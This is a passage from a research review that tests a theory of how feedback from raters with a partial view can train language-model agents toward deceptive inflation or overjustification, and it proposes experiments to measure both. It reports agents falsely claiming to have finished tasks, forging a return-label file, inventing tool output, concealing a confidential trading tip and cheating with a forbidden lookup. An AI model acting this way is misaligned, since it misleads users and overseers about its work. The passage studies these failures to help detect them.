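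One of these projects does compare two rewards on the same tasks. In *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026), an agent trained with a reward for reaching the goal by any route succeeded on 51.6% of 465 test tasks. With a reward that recognised only one reference route, the agent succeeded on 41.1%, barely above the 38.7% it managed without training. In one group of eight attempts, seven succeeded but only one followed the reference route. The narrow reward therefore treated the other six successes as failures, and training pushed the agent away from them. In the theory's terms, the narrow reward underestimates good work. The comparison measured only task success, so it does not show whether the narrow reward also encourages false claims.

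None of these projects trains the same agent under three kinds of judge, one who sees the report, one who sees the full record and one who sees the final state, and then counts false claims of success under each. Comparing the projects' results would not replace that experiment, because the tasks, models and rewards all differ. Outsiders would also struggle to reconstruct the comparison, because developers who release a research agent typically do not include a runnable version of its training reward, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

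### Sandboxes in which cheating pays

The agents in these experiments worked in sandboxes that researchers built to make misconduct possible and easy to measure. In SearchQA, the lookup is always available, always returns the right answer and carries no penalty. The best agent without it answered just under half of the questions correctly, so cheating roughly doubled the reward, and it is unsurprising that agents learned to cheat. The near-100% rate reflects the strength of that incentive and doesn't measure how often agents would cheat where shortcuts are rare, unreliable or risky. An experimenter could find out more by varying how often the lookup is right, since using it should stop raising the reward once ordinary search is more accurate.

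The role-playing task has a different limitation, because the agent only read in its prompt that it had miscalculated a client's taxes, and then chose what to tell the client. A model might treat this as a request to play a dishonest character, which would help to explain why even untrained models deceived the client in most cases. A better test would require an agent to report damage it had really done to a file during training, because both the misconduct and the report would be its own.

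Labels can also make the behaviour look worse than it is. In one of Li and colleagues' examples of undisclosed use, the agent had to say whether two universities were in the same country. It found both locations by ordinary search, used the lookup anyway, and then cited the search results. The agent broke a rule and left this out of its report, but its answer was true and the evidence it cited supported it. A score that treats this case the same as one with an invented source will overstate how badly a rater would be misled.

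Removing all temptation would not solve the problem either. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* points out that if tasks are so easy that a model always does the work it reports, training can't distinguish a model that learned to finish the work from one that learned to say it had. The two would behave alike until they met a hard task. A useful sandbox therefore needs tasks of varying difficulty, in which honest work is usually rewarded but sometimes takes more effort than a false report.

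## Studies of raters and models without feedback training

In the theory by Lang and colleagues, raters misjudge what they cannot see, so training rewards behavior that benefits from their mistakes, and the finished model misleads people. Several 2026 studies each examine one of these steps without training a policy on feedback. Some test how raters judge, and others test how finished models behave toward people who have less information than the models do.

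### A judge that reads the files but not the results

Park and Choi's website experiment also shows what happens when a capable rater can't see the outcome. An evaluator accepted or rejected an agent's edits to a sign-up page, with six edits in each of nine runs, or 54 in total. Park and Choi describe the agent only as a frontier model and the judge that read its files only as a stronger model.

A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties of the page: its size, the length of its text, the number of steps in the sign-up and whether it had a clear call to action. The agent claimed that all 54 edits would raise sign-ups, but 56% of them lowered the number or left it unchanged.

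The judge read the complete files, the changes in each edit and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject edits by default and warned that decorative additions could hurt sign-ups. It never saw the sign-ups themselves. The published rates correspond to these counts for the 18 edits it judged:

| Judge's verdict | Edits that did not help | Edits that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4 | 5 |
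| Rejected | 6 | 3 |

The judge therefore accepted 40% of the edits that did not help, and these made up 44% of the edits it accepted. With so few edits, there is little evidence that it could tell good ones from bad ones, because a judge that accepted nine of the 18 at random would pick at least five of the eight helpful ones about 32% of the time.

The judge could work out the page's size and count its steps, but it had no information about how visitors would respond to them. It relied instead on common web design advice, which plays the role of the rater's belief in the theory. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits that reduced sign-ups by 23, and it rejected three edits that increased them. Two were rewrites that gained 15 and 16 sign-ups, which it rejected for possibly breaking some links. The third gained 7 by removing a step in which users verified their details, and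 the judge rejected it because the extra accounts would be unverified. A site's owner might well agree, so this rejection may reflect a flaw in the measure of success more than an error by the judge.

In the judge's three runs, sign-ups averaged 100 at their peak and 87 at the end. The judge rated every edit it accepted after the peak as an improvement. If its verdicts are consistent with one another, the final page had a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the page at the peak. The lemma about pairs of policies then implies deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, although nobody trained a model on the verdicts.

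The evaluator that relied on the agent's own claims was designed to keep any edit the agent gave reasons for, so it accepted all 18 of the agent's edits. It behaves like a rater who sees only the report and always believes it.

### When success is visible on the page

Park and Choi also ran a control task in which the evaluators could check success by reading the page. The page had to contain a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. With the same number of runs and edits, the judge made no mistakes. The evaluator that trusted the agent still accepted every edit, and half of those edits achieved nothing.

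The theory predicts this for a rater who sees and understands everything, but the two tasks differ in more than visibility. On the control task, the useless edits were mostly harmless extras that the agent added after the page had met all five requirements. A judge with a checklist can reject those more easily than it can recognise a plausible change that drives visitors away.

An earlier version of the control task gives a closer comparison. At first the judge received shortened files and no list of changes, and 17% of the edits it accepted were useless. When it received the full files, the list of changes and its earlier verdicts, that share fell to zero. Only the judge's information changed, although it changed in several ways at once and the judge assessed few edits. One could run the same test on the original task by giving the judge the simulator's formula. If the judge then stopped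 making mistakes, missing information must have caused them.

The size of the effect depends on the simulator, whose formula assigned no benefit to additions such as customer testimonials. Park and Choi therefore claim only that a gap exists between the judge and the true results, not that it would be equally large elsewhere. They also cite research on real websites in which, by some reports, around two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible either did not help or did harm.

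### Fifty raters and 200 swapped choices

The theory assumes that raters have stable values and choose according to the Boltzmann formula, with only random errors. Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when an experimenter replaces the option they chose with another, an effect called choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether this also happens when people compare chatbot replies.

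Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic released for training reward models. They had to explain ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page showed them the reply they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people never objected. One participant had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other reply for its "specific and accurate information", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

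This result does not show that 91% of human preferences are meaningless. The software recorded each choice before the swap, so the swap would not have changed the label used in training. Participants also saw only one reply when they wrote their explanation and had to remember the other. Some noticed the swap but kept quiet; nine people who had never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants who thought two replies were almost equally good also had little reason to care which one they were shown. A rater who follows the Boltzmann formula could behave in the same way.

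Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, a less striking result but a more informative one about label quality. If everyone shared the same values and all pairs were equally hard, two raters who each picked the better reply 67% of the time would agree about this often, since 0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56. Such raters are noisy, but enough comparisons would still reveal the better reply because they choose it more often than not.

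Wu also tested 15 language models as judges, with 200 pairs each. When Wu told the models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The models could see their earlier reasoning, which helped some of them detect the error. When Wu removed that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

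Open pressure changed the models' choices much more often than a false reminder did. In another condition, Wu correctly reminded the models of their choice but told them that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time, even though these judges could see everything relevant. A policy trained on such a judge could learn to argue for its own work, and showing the judge more facts would not necessarily prevent this.

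Wu also trained reward models after reversing a share of the dataset's labels at random. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice. Reversing half of the labels left them with no information about quality. Wu then generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used the reward model trained on these labels to pick the best. Its picks were no better than random ones, but the scores it gave them rose with the number of replies available.

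The reward model gave higher scores for features that had nothing to do with quality. No rater believed anything false about these replies, though a developer who saw only the rising scores might suspect deceptive inflation. Reversing even a moderate share of the labels made the model rely more on length. When Wu reversed 30% of them, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

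### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

Random errors become less important as comparisons accumulate, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many errors are not random. They divide ratings into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes:** the rater has no view but answers because the task requires an answer.
- **Constructed preferences:** the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording or order might produce a different answer.
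- **Measurement artefacts:** the question is at fault, for example because one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive.
- **Genuine preferences:** the rater's answer stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

A study of two datasets of ratings found that inconsistent raters skewed the results in a particular direction. Removing those raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters therefore differed from the others as a group, but the remaining ratings may not be closer to the truth, because consistent raters can also share a bias.

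Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. Their criticism of human feedback applies most to questions about values, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral. It applies less to most experiments relevant to the theory, because these used tasks with checkable results, such as whether a television has 8K resolution or a program passes its tests.

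Where the criticism does apply, it is a more serious problem for the theory than a false belief. A customer who wants 8K resolution and wrongly believes that a television has it can correct the mistake by reading the specifications. Showing a rater more of what happened would not give them a view on whether a joke is offensive if they have none. Without that preference, there is no true value G for the rating to overestimate, and the true return J and both errors are undefined.

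### Which predictions survive imperfect raters

If raters do have settled values but misjudge even what they can see, the lemma still holds, because its algebra works for any two sets of values and estimates. The effect on the five predictions depends on whether the mistakes are random (they cancel out on average whatever the policy does) or systematic (they favour some kinds of behaviour).

| Prediction | Random mistakes | Systematic mistakes |
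|---|---|---|
| A full view prevents both failures | Survives with enough comparisons | Fails, because training can reward the bias |
| Inflation stays where raters cannot see | Survives with enough comparisons | Survives only as a comparison between hidden and visible outcomes |
| Behaviour switches at a threshold of belief | Survives, but with a less clear switch in practice | The threshold moves |
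| Suspicion can turn inflation into overjustification | Survives in the same tasks | Survives if the bias is small enough not to change which policy looks best |
| The gap disappears if raters know the policy and reason ideally | Survives on average | Does not apply, because the raters do not reason ideally |

Suppose raters overrate every padded answer by 2 points, whether or not they can check it, and hiding the outcome makes them overrate a false answer by 3 more. Raters would then overrate a padded false answer by 5 points when the outcome is hidden and by 2 when it is visible. Overrating in the visible condition would not refute the theory, because the theory explains only the 3-point difference between the conditions. An experiment with only one condition could not separate the two effects.

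Preferences that depend on wording also make the thresholds harder to test. An experimenter who words the questions about raters' beliefs differently from the rating task may measure a level of trust that did not influence training. The two tasks should therefore describe the policy and the evidence in the same way.

### Telling a model what its reader knows

At the other end of the chain is the experiment by Shkolnikov with a fictional trading agent, which varied whether the manager already knew about a confidential tip. The models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, had 26 and 27 billion parameters. Shkolnikov measured their preference for concealing the tip by comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers before the model gave either:

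q = P(deceptive answer) / (P(deceptive answer) + P(truthful answer)).

If a model gave the deceptive answer a probability of 0.3 and the truthful one 0.1, q would be 0.75. This measure avoids mistaking a random choice of words for a preference. By this measure, both models leaned more towards concealment when the manager did not already know about the tip, but the size of the difference depended on the wording of the question.

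A follow-up tested whether the models were responding to how much the report could change the manager's mind. In its three conditions, the manager had no record of the trade's origin, a record of only its date, or a full record that named the source. The models' answers to check questions did not separate the date-only condition from the other two as intended, so the experiment could not show whether concealment declines gradually as the manager knows more.

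It is also unclear whether the models concealed the tip because doing so was profitable. Telling the agent to maximise returns raised concealment when concealment protected the profits, by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen with positively worded questions. But it also raised concealment by 3 and 4 points when concealment would forfeit the profits. An agent trying to maximise returns should have become more honest in that case. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models too often failed questions testing whether they understood the payoffs.

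None of these effects shows that training on feedback taught the models to conceal. Both models had finished training before the experiment began, and Shkolnikov did not compare them with earlier versions. Language models learn from text that contains many stories about people hiding things from an uninformed boss. A model that continues such a story convincingly would respond to what the manager knows even if no rater had ever judged its answers. The prompt also supplied much of the story. Stating the deceptive tactic outright raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving the agent only a goal and a reason to conceal. Shkolnikov does not settle where any tactics missing from the prompt came from, but names pretraining as a possible source.

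To trace the effect to feedback, an experimenter would have to measure it in the same model before RLHF, after RLHF with outcomes hidden from raters, and after RLHF with outcomes shown. If the effect were, for example, 10 points before RLHF, 35 with outcomes hidden and 12 with outcomes shown, that would suggest that hiding outcomes in training made the model more sensitive to what its reader knows. An effect of 30 points in all three cases would suggest that the sensitivity had another cause.

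Finding no such effect in a model would not refute the theory either, because a model acting on a habit learned by trial and error could mislead informed and uninformed managers equally often.

### False reports from current agents

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current agents mislead their users about everyday work. Its benchmark has 477 tasks in simulated apps, such as email, shopping and payments. Each task puts the agent under pressure, such as an order from an apparent authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches, but leaves it an honest way to respond. Runs averaged 16 turns.

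A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then checked each agent's reports three times per run against the record of what the agent had seen and done. It did not count failed work as deception if the agent admitted the failure, and it ignored false claims that the agent later corrected. It classified the remaining deception as falsification (an explicit false statement), concealment (leaving out an important fact the agent knew) or equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem).

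| Model | Runs with a clear verdict | Deceptive runs | Falsification | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 472 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 405 | 1.7% | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 466 | 2.1% | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 465 | 6.2% | 23 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 466 | 12.7% | 44 | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 465 | 14.2% | 65 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 414 | 15.0% | 49 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 468 | 16.5% | 61 | 15 |
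| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 459 | 24.8% | 90 | 18 |

Explicit false statements made up 83% of the cases that the judge could classify, and only two cases in total were equivocation. In many of the published examples, the model falsely claims to have finished the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search allowance while cleaning an inbox, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX invented tool output and return numbers for an Amazon return that had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist but gave up on removing the songs that the user also wanted removed, then reported only the additions.

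The exact ranking is uncertain. The judge was one of the nine models under test, and it reached no clear verdict on 72 of GPT-6 Astra's runs. If all of those were deceptive, Astra's rate would be about 17%. The judge also needed only a false statement and a record that contradicted it to find falsification, so the category includes some claims that the agent may have believed. For example, an agent can announce success in the same message as a command that then fails. Including such claims matters less for the theory, because its definitions do not require intent.

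The pressure does not fully explain the false reports. Zhang and colleagues reran 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived after an order from an authority, but delivered the order later. When they scheduled it for turn 15, the agent often finished before it arrived. Six runs were still deceptive, and in four of them the agent had not received the order.

One pair of runs suggests how training could reward such reports. The user wanted to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem, while the other wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second run received the higher score for completing the task, so a developer who used that score as a reward would have reinforced the forgery.

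The benchmark cannot show that anything like this happened to the nine models, because it doesn't vary what users can see or what raters could see during training. It therefore can't test whether agents report more honestly to users who can read the record. Claude Opus 5 never misled its users and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in a quarter of its runs, though both models' users could see the same things. The developers may have given raters different views, but the models also differ in ability, training data and much else, so the difference can't be attributed to what raters saw. Nobody rated the reports, so the benchmark doesn't measure apparent return either.

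It could still supply test tasks for the missing experiment, which would compare agents trained with raters who read only their reports to agents trained with raters who also read the record of their actions. Each task also has a version without the pressure, so the tests would show whether hiding the record from raters in training had led to false reports in ordinary work or only when something went wrong.

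## The search for overjustification in language models

A truthful agent can still overjustify by giving up time, accuracy or the reader's patience to prove its work to a rater who would otherwise underrate it. Counting false claims cannot detect this, so a truthful but needlessly thorough chatbot would have scored perfectly on the measure that Liang and colleagues used for deception.

### Three conditions

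Behaviour should count as overjustification if it meets three conditions:

1. It corrects an underestimate. Without the extra evidence, the rater would rate the same work too low.
2. It lowers true value. By the rater's own standards, the policy would do better without it.
3. It recedes when the rater can see the work directly.

The first two follow Lang and colleagues' definition. The third follows from their explanation of the cause, since a rater who sees the work doesn't need proof of it.

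An example from the appendix by Lang and colleagues meets all three conditions. The numbers here are invented to fit it. An agent has three steps and can go straight to a finished state worth 1 per step, for a total of 3. It can also spend the first step in a forbidden state worth −10, for a total of −8. The rater cannot tell these two routes apart, thinks them equally likely, and values both at −2.5. A third route spends the first step in a harmless state that is worth 0 and visible to the rater, for a total of 2. RLHF selects the third route because the rater can see that the agent avoided the forbidden state, even though the direct route is worth 1 more. If the rater could see the forbidden state, they would value the direct route at 3, and the agent would have no reason to take the detour.

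The formal definition covers much more than alibis. Skipping the NumPy installation under a trusting rater meets both definitions, although the agent explains nothing. Even a merely incompetent agent can satisfy Definition 4.4. In the CUDA example, when CUDA will probably fail to install, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, and a suspicious rater underestimates that policy. An agent that tries to install CUDA without any drivers always fails, and the log shows the failure. Its true return is −5, compared with 1 for stopping, but it meets the definition because the rater does not underestimate it.

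Training would not select this agent, because it also looks worse than the best policy. The definition of overjustification, unlike that of deceptive inflation, does not require a higher apparent return. Experimenters should therefore report the apparent return as well as the two inequalities.

The experimenter also needs a behavioural measure, such as how often the agent supplies evidence that the task did not require. To check whether this evidence affects the score, the experimenter can delete it, leave the work unchanged, and ask new raters to score the result. In the NumPy example, a rater whose trust is 0.1 values a successful installation with a verbose log at 4. If the experimenter deleted the verbose output, the estimate would fall to 0.5. An agent that skipped NumPy would have no such evidence to delete.

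### Long answers

Long answers are the most familiar candidate for overjustification. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, cites a study by Singhal and colleagues in which longer responses accounted for most of the reward gained through RLHF. Wen and colleagues describe the same study as a case where a model learned to write long answers of lower quality. This lower quality bears on the second condition, the loss of true value. It does not show that raters would have underrated shorter answers, or that the answers would have become shorter if raters had been able to check them.

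Several other mechanisms produce long answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats verbosity as a shortcut. A reward model compresses many human values into one score, which still rewards surface traits that usually accompany good answers. A policy can produce those traits more easily than it can improve its reasoning. This can happen without raters doubting anything. When Wu reversed preference labels at random, the reward model came to rely more on length, even though random reversals don't reflect any belief about hidden work.

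Raters may also prefer long answers. If they value the detail, the extra length doesn't make the answer worse for them, so the second condition fails. If they mistake length for quality, they overrate long answers, which is a different error from underrating short ones. The judge used by Kenton and colleagues favoured long critiques, and Kadam notes that length bias distorts the verdicts of language-model judges more generally.

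Answers can grow longer even when a program, rather than a rater, checks every result against a known solution. Kadam cites Liu and colleagues, who found that GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at the same task, has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. In its original form, GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens of each answer. A penalty of 1 therefore comes to 0.01 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token for one of 1,000, so training discourages each token of the longer answer less.

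| Cause of long answers | What raters get wrong | Likely effect of showing raters the work |
|---|---|---|
| Overjustification | They underrate good short answers | Answers become shorter |
| Length hides mistakes | They overrate bad long answers | Answers become shorter |
| Raters value detail | Nothing | No change |
| Raters mistake length for quality | They overrate long answers | Little change |
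| Reward-model shortcut | Nothing in particular | Answers become shorter if the labels become less noisy |
| Bias in GRPO | Nothing, since there may be no rater | No change |

Three of these causes predict shorter answers when raters see more, so even a controlled experiment would be ambiguous if it recorded only length. To distinguish overjustification from the other two, researchers would have to match label noise between the groups and measure whether raters underrate good short answers or overrate bad long ones.

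### Explanations that win approval

The rates that Wen and colleagues published show little evidence of overjustification, although their question-answering model learned to argue more convincingly. On a rough estimate that assumes correctness did not change, underestimation on question answering rose by about 5 percentage points with the task-specific reward and fell by 1 point with the general reward. On the programming task it stayed the same. The 1-point fall would disappear if correctness had risen by 2 points. The first condition, a fall in underestimation, therefore fails or very nearly fails. The second also fails, because the models did not become less accurate.

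The comparison that used known answers as the reward comes closer, because its raters often answered "unsure". Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as not approving, so a correct answer that left a rater undecided counts as underrated.

This comparison also provides a better reference policy. The model trained on known answers was more accurate than the one trained on imitated human judgements but gained less approval, so by the lemma about pairs of policies, the less accurate model must show inflation, overjustification or both. Inflation clearly accounts for part of the difference. Whether the less accurate model also meets the definition of overjustification depends on how often raters rejected correct answers from each model, which Wen and colleagues do not report separately. Even if the model met the definition, its behaviour would include inventing quotations, which are not proof of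 good work.

Nobody then trained the accurate but unconvincing model on hurried raters' approval. If overjustification occurred, the model should give better explanations but fewer correct answers, and its accuracy should not fall if the raters had the answer key. A fall in accuracy alone would not show overjustification, because the model might instead have returned to arguing for wrong answers.

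### Accuracy lost to make solutions checkable

The best-measured loss comes from research that deliberately made solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. They first rewarded a model only for reaching the known answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately than those from the model before this training.

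The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer, so there was nobody to convince, though a reader might see several solutions to one problem as an attempt to do so.

Their alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It trains on an equal number of each, drawn from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
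2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, training favours correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it favours incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

Both models then start again from their original state, but the new verifier also trains on the latest prover's attempts to fool it. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's. It was more accurate than the untrained model but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and that of the model trained only for correctness at 80%.

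If only correct answers matter, the second condition holds, but the first may not. The main results show how often contractors judged solutions correctly, without separating the good solutions they rejected from the bad ones they accepted. If most of their errors were accepting bad solutions, clearer writing would have reduced overestimation rather than underestimation.

The nearest evidence on the third condition comes from changing the verifier's size. With a verifier as large as the prover, Kirchner and colleagues got accurate solutions that were hard to read, as one would expect if the prover stops giving proof to a verifier that can do the mathematics itself. But they could not rule out poor tuning as the cause, and they suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. Results hardly changed when the verifier's computing power ranged from about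 one thousandth to one sixtieth of the prover's. They did not test a verifier that could see the correct answer.

The helpful prover's reward may explain part of the lost accuracy. For each problem, the software compares a solution's verifier score with the average for the batch, and the reward depends on the result.

| Solution | Score 0.2 above average | Score 0.2 below average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 | −1 |
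| Incorrect | −0.2 | −1 |

A correct but slightly unconvincing solution thus receives a lower reward than a wrong but slightly convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of correctness because this made training work better. In the theory, by contrast, people want good work and reward proof of it only because they cannot see the work itself. Here the software penalised a solution for failing to convince even when it had identified the solution as correct.

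Whether the tax is a loss depends on what people do with the answers. Suppose a correct answer gains 1, a wrong answer that someone acts on loses L, and a rejected answer is worth 0. If nobody can check the answers, the 80% model is worth 0.8 − 0.2L. If people can check the 60% model's answers perfectly, they reject the wrong ones, and the model is worth 0.6. The checkable model is therefore better whenever L is above 1, which is when acting on a wrong answer does more harm than a correct answer does good. Real checking is imperfect, which would raise this threshold. An experimenter who measured value only by accuracy would call the behaviour overjustification whether or not L is above 1.

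Kim and Lee show that the tax can be avoided, at least by the measure they used. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. They compared this method with their own version of the original game on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
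| Trained in the original game | 22.3% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by a translator | 56.9% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the drop from 57.0% to 22.3% doesn't look like an unavoidable result of giving evidence. In the original game, one text serves as both the working and the proof, and the model may do badly because it has no space to reason before the proof. Kim and Lee also raise this possibility. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, so it is unclear whether the translator preserved the full gain in checkability as well as the accuracy.

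This matters for the theory because its examples impose a trade-off. The PhD student has only an hour with the adviser, and the agent can't prove that it installed NumPy without filling the log. If a model can do its best work first and write the proof afterwards, overjustification can waste only the effort of writing and reading that proof. Kim and Lee also noticed that the translator's output generally became shorter and more structured during training. Better evidence can be shorter, which is another reason not to use length as the measure.

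### Extra work by coding agents

Coding agents can document their work by writing tests, adding comments, logging every step and sending status reports. Any of these might help a reviewer who cannot inspect all the code, but all of them take time to read and maintain.

Kadam's figures concern the code itself. They come from a study using SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python projects and scored twice as high on structural erosion, a measure of decay in how code is organised. Verbosity and erosion both grew in most runs. Instructions to write good code lowered the initial levels but did not slow the growth.

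These results provide some evidence of harm, since long and badly organised code is harder to change. They don't show that the extra code corrected anyone's underestimate, and duplicated code would hardly help a reviewer confirm that a program works. The code also grew with each extension, which looks more like accumulating clutter than an effort to reassure a rater. In another comparison that Kadam cites, generated code was shorter than the reference solutions but more complicated. He names RLHF's length bias and the GRPO bias as plausible causes of verbosity, but adds that neither study measured code quality directly.

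In one of Kadam's own experiments, models revised their code in response to a static analyser, a program that flags likely faults without running the code. The analyser then reported fewer issues, but a language-model judge rated the revised code lower for every model tested. The second condition may hold, if the judge was right. The first is doubtful, because the drop in warnings may mean that the analyser began to overrate bad code, not that it had underrated good code. The experiment did not include the third, because the analyser could read the entire program from the start.

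Tests are a better candidate than long code because researchers can measure their value. They could plant small faults in a program and count how many each added test catches. A test that catches no fault the others miss adds little protection. If agents wrote more of these redundant tests for reviewers who could not run the program than for reviewers who could, and reviewers had underrated the same work without the tests, this would be evidence of overjustification.

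### Why it is harder to detect than inflation

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment that directly tests a language model for overjustification. The searches did not cover forums, news or other websites, so a test may exist elsewhere. The clearest demonstrations are still the simulations by Lang and colleagues, which did not use a language model.

Overjustification would be easy to miss because the finished work shows no sign of error. Learning the outcome lowered people's ratings of the misleading shopping chatbot, but it might not change their ratings of an agent that overjustified. In the NumPy example, the rater values the verbose policy correctly but misjudges the quiet installation, which the agent no longer performs. An experimenter has to recover that behaviour and have raters score it.

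The usual tools for finding reward hacking also miss overjustification. Wang and colleagues define the "proxy gap" as an output's true value minus the score it receives in training. For the verbose policy, this gap averages zero. A developer who searched for outputs with scores above their true value would find none, although the policy loses an average of half a unit of value per run.

To measure overjustification, researchers also have to decide how much people's time is worth. They can count false claims about a television without deciding how bad the claims are, but they cannot call a status report wasteful until they have put a value on the reader's time. The person whose time is wasted may not be the rater. A reviewer might spend a minute looking at 50 new tests and rate them highly, while another programmer has to maintain them for years. If the true return leaves out that programmer's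 time, the extra tests won't lower it.

Finally, overjustification requires raters who underrate good work, but the raters in most of the training experiments, such as the simulated shoppers, overrated bad work. The verifier in the prover game is an exception, because each round trained it on solutions written to deceive it. This may be why the clearest loss of accuracy appeared in that study, though its reward rule is an equally good explanation.

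### A test with an optional proof of work

The following experiment, with invented numbers, would measure all three conditions. A coding agent has 12 tool calls in which to repair faults in small programs. Each repair takes two calls and is worth 1. With one more call, the agent can attach a recording of the program failing before the repair and working afterwards. The agent can finish six repairs without recordings or four with them. Raters know that they should value only working repairs, so the loss from recording is exactly the value of the repairs the agent could have made instead.

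The software runs hidden tests and lists only repairs that pass them, so the agent can't inflate its list. Raters do not know this. Before training, they see the record of earlier agents whose lists were less reliable, which determines how much they trust a listed repair that has no recording. Language models could serve as the raters. If people did, the researchers would have to explain the deception to them afterwards.

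| Training condition | Apparent value of six plain repairs | Apparent value of four recorded repairs | Predicted choice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results hidden, trust 90% | 5.4 | 4 | Plain repairs | 6 |
| Test results hidden, trust 40% | 2.4 | 4 | Recorded repairs | 4 |
| Test results shown, trust 40% | 6 | 4 | Plain repairs | 6 |

In the middle row, the recordings remove an underestimate of 3.6, but the agent makes two fewer repairs. In the bottom row, the same suspicious raters can see the results, which tests whether the agent then makes fewer recordings. As a further check, other suspicious raters should score the agent's list with the recordings removed. The estimate should fall from 4 to 1.6.

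The agent should also be able to attach a decoy, a recording of the same length and price that shows only the program starting up and so gives no evidence about the repair. If training makes the agent attach real recordings but not decoys, it has learned to supply evidence. If it attaches both equally often, raters or the reward model probably favour longer submissions.

Varying the number of calls a recording takes gives a sharper prediction. If a recording takes c calls, the agent can finish 12/(2 + c) recorded repairs. Recording beats plain repairs when raters' trust is below 2/(2 + c). At 40% trust, the agent should make recordings that take one or two calls, completing four or three repairs respectively. It should skip recordings that take four calls and complete six repairs. The true loss should therefore grow as recordings take more calls, then vanish once they take too many to be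 worth making. A simple preference for recordings could also weaken as they took more calls, but it would not depend on whether the raters could see the test results.

A negative result is informative only if the raters' measured trust is well below the threshold, they prefer four recorded repairs to six plain ones, and the agent tries recordings often enough during training for the feedback to reinforce them. If these conditions hold and the agent still attaches no more recordings than an agent whose raters saw the test results, the prediction fails. It also fails if both agents attach many recordings even though the raters who saw the results marked them down, because hidden outcomes could not then explain why the agents attach them.
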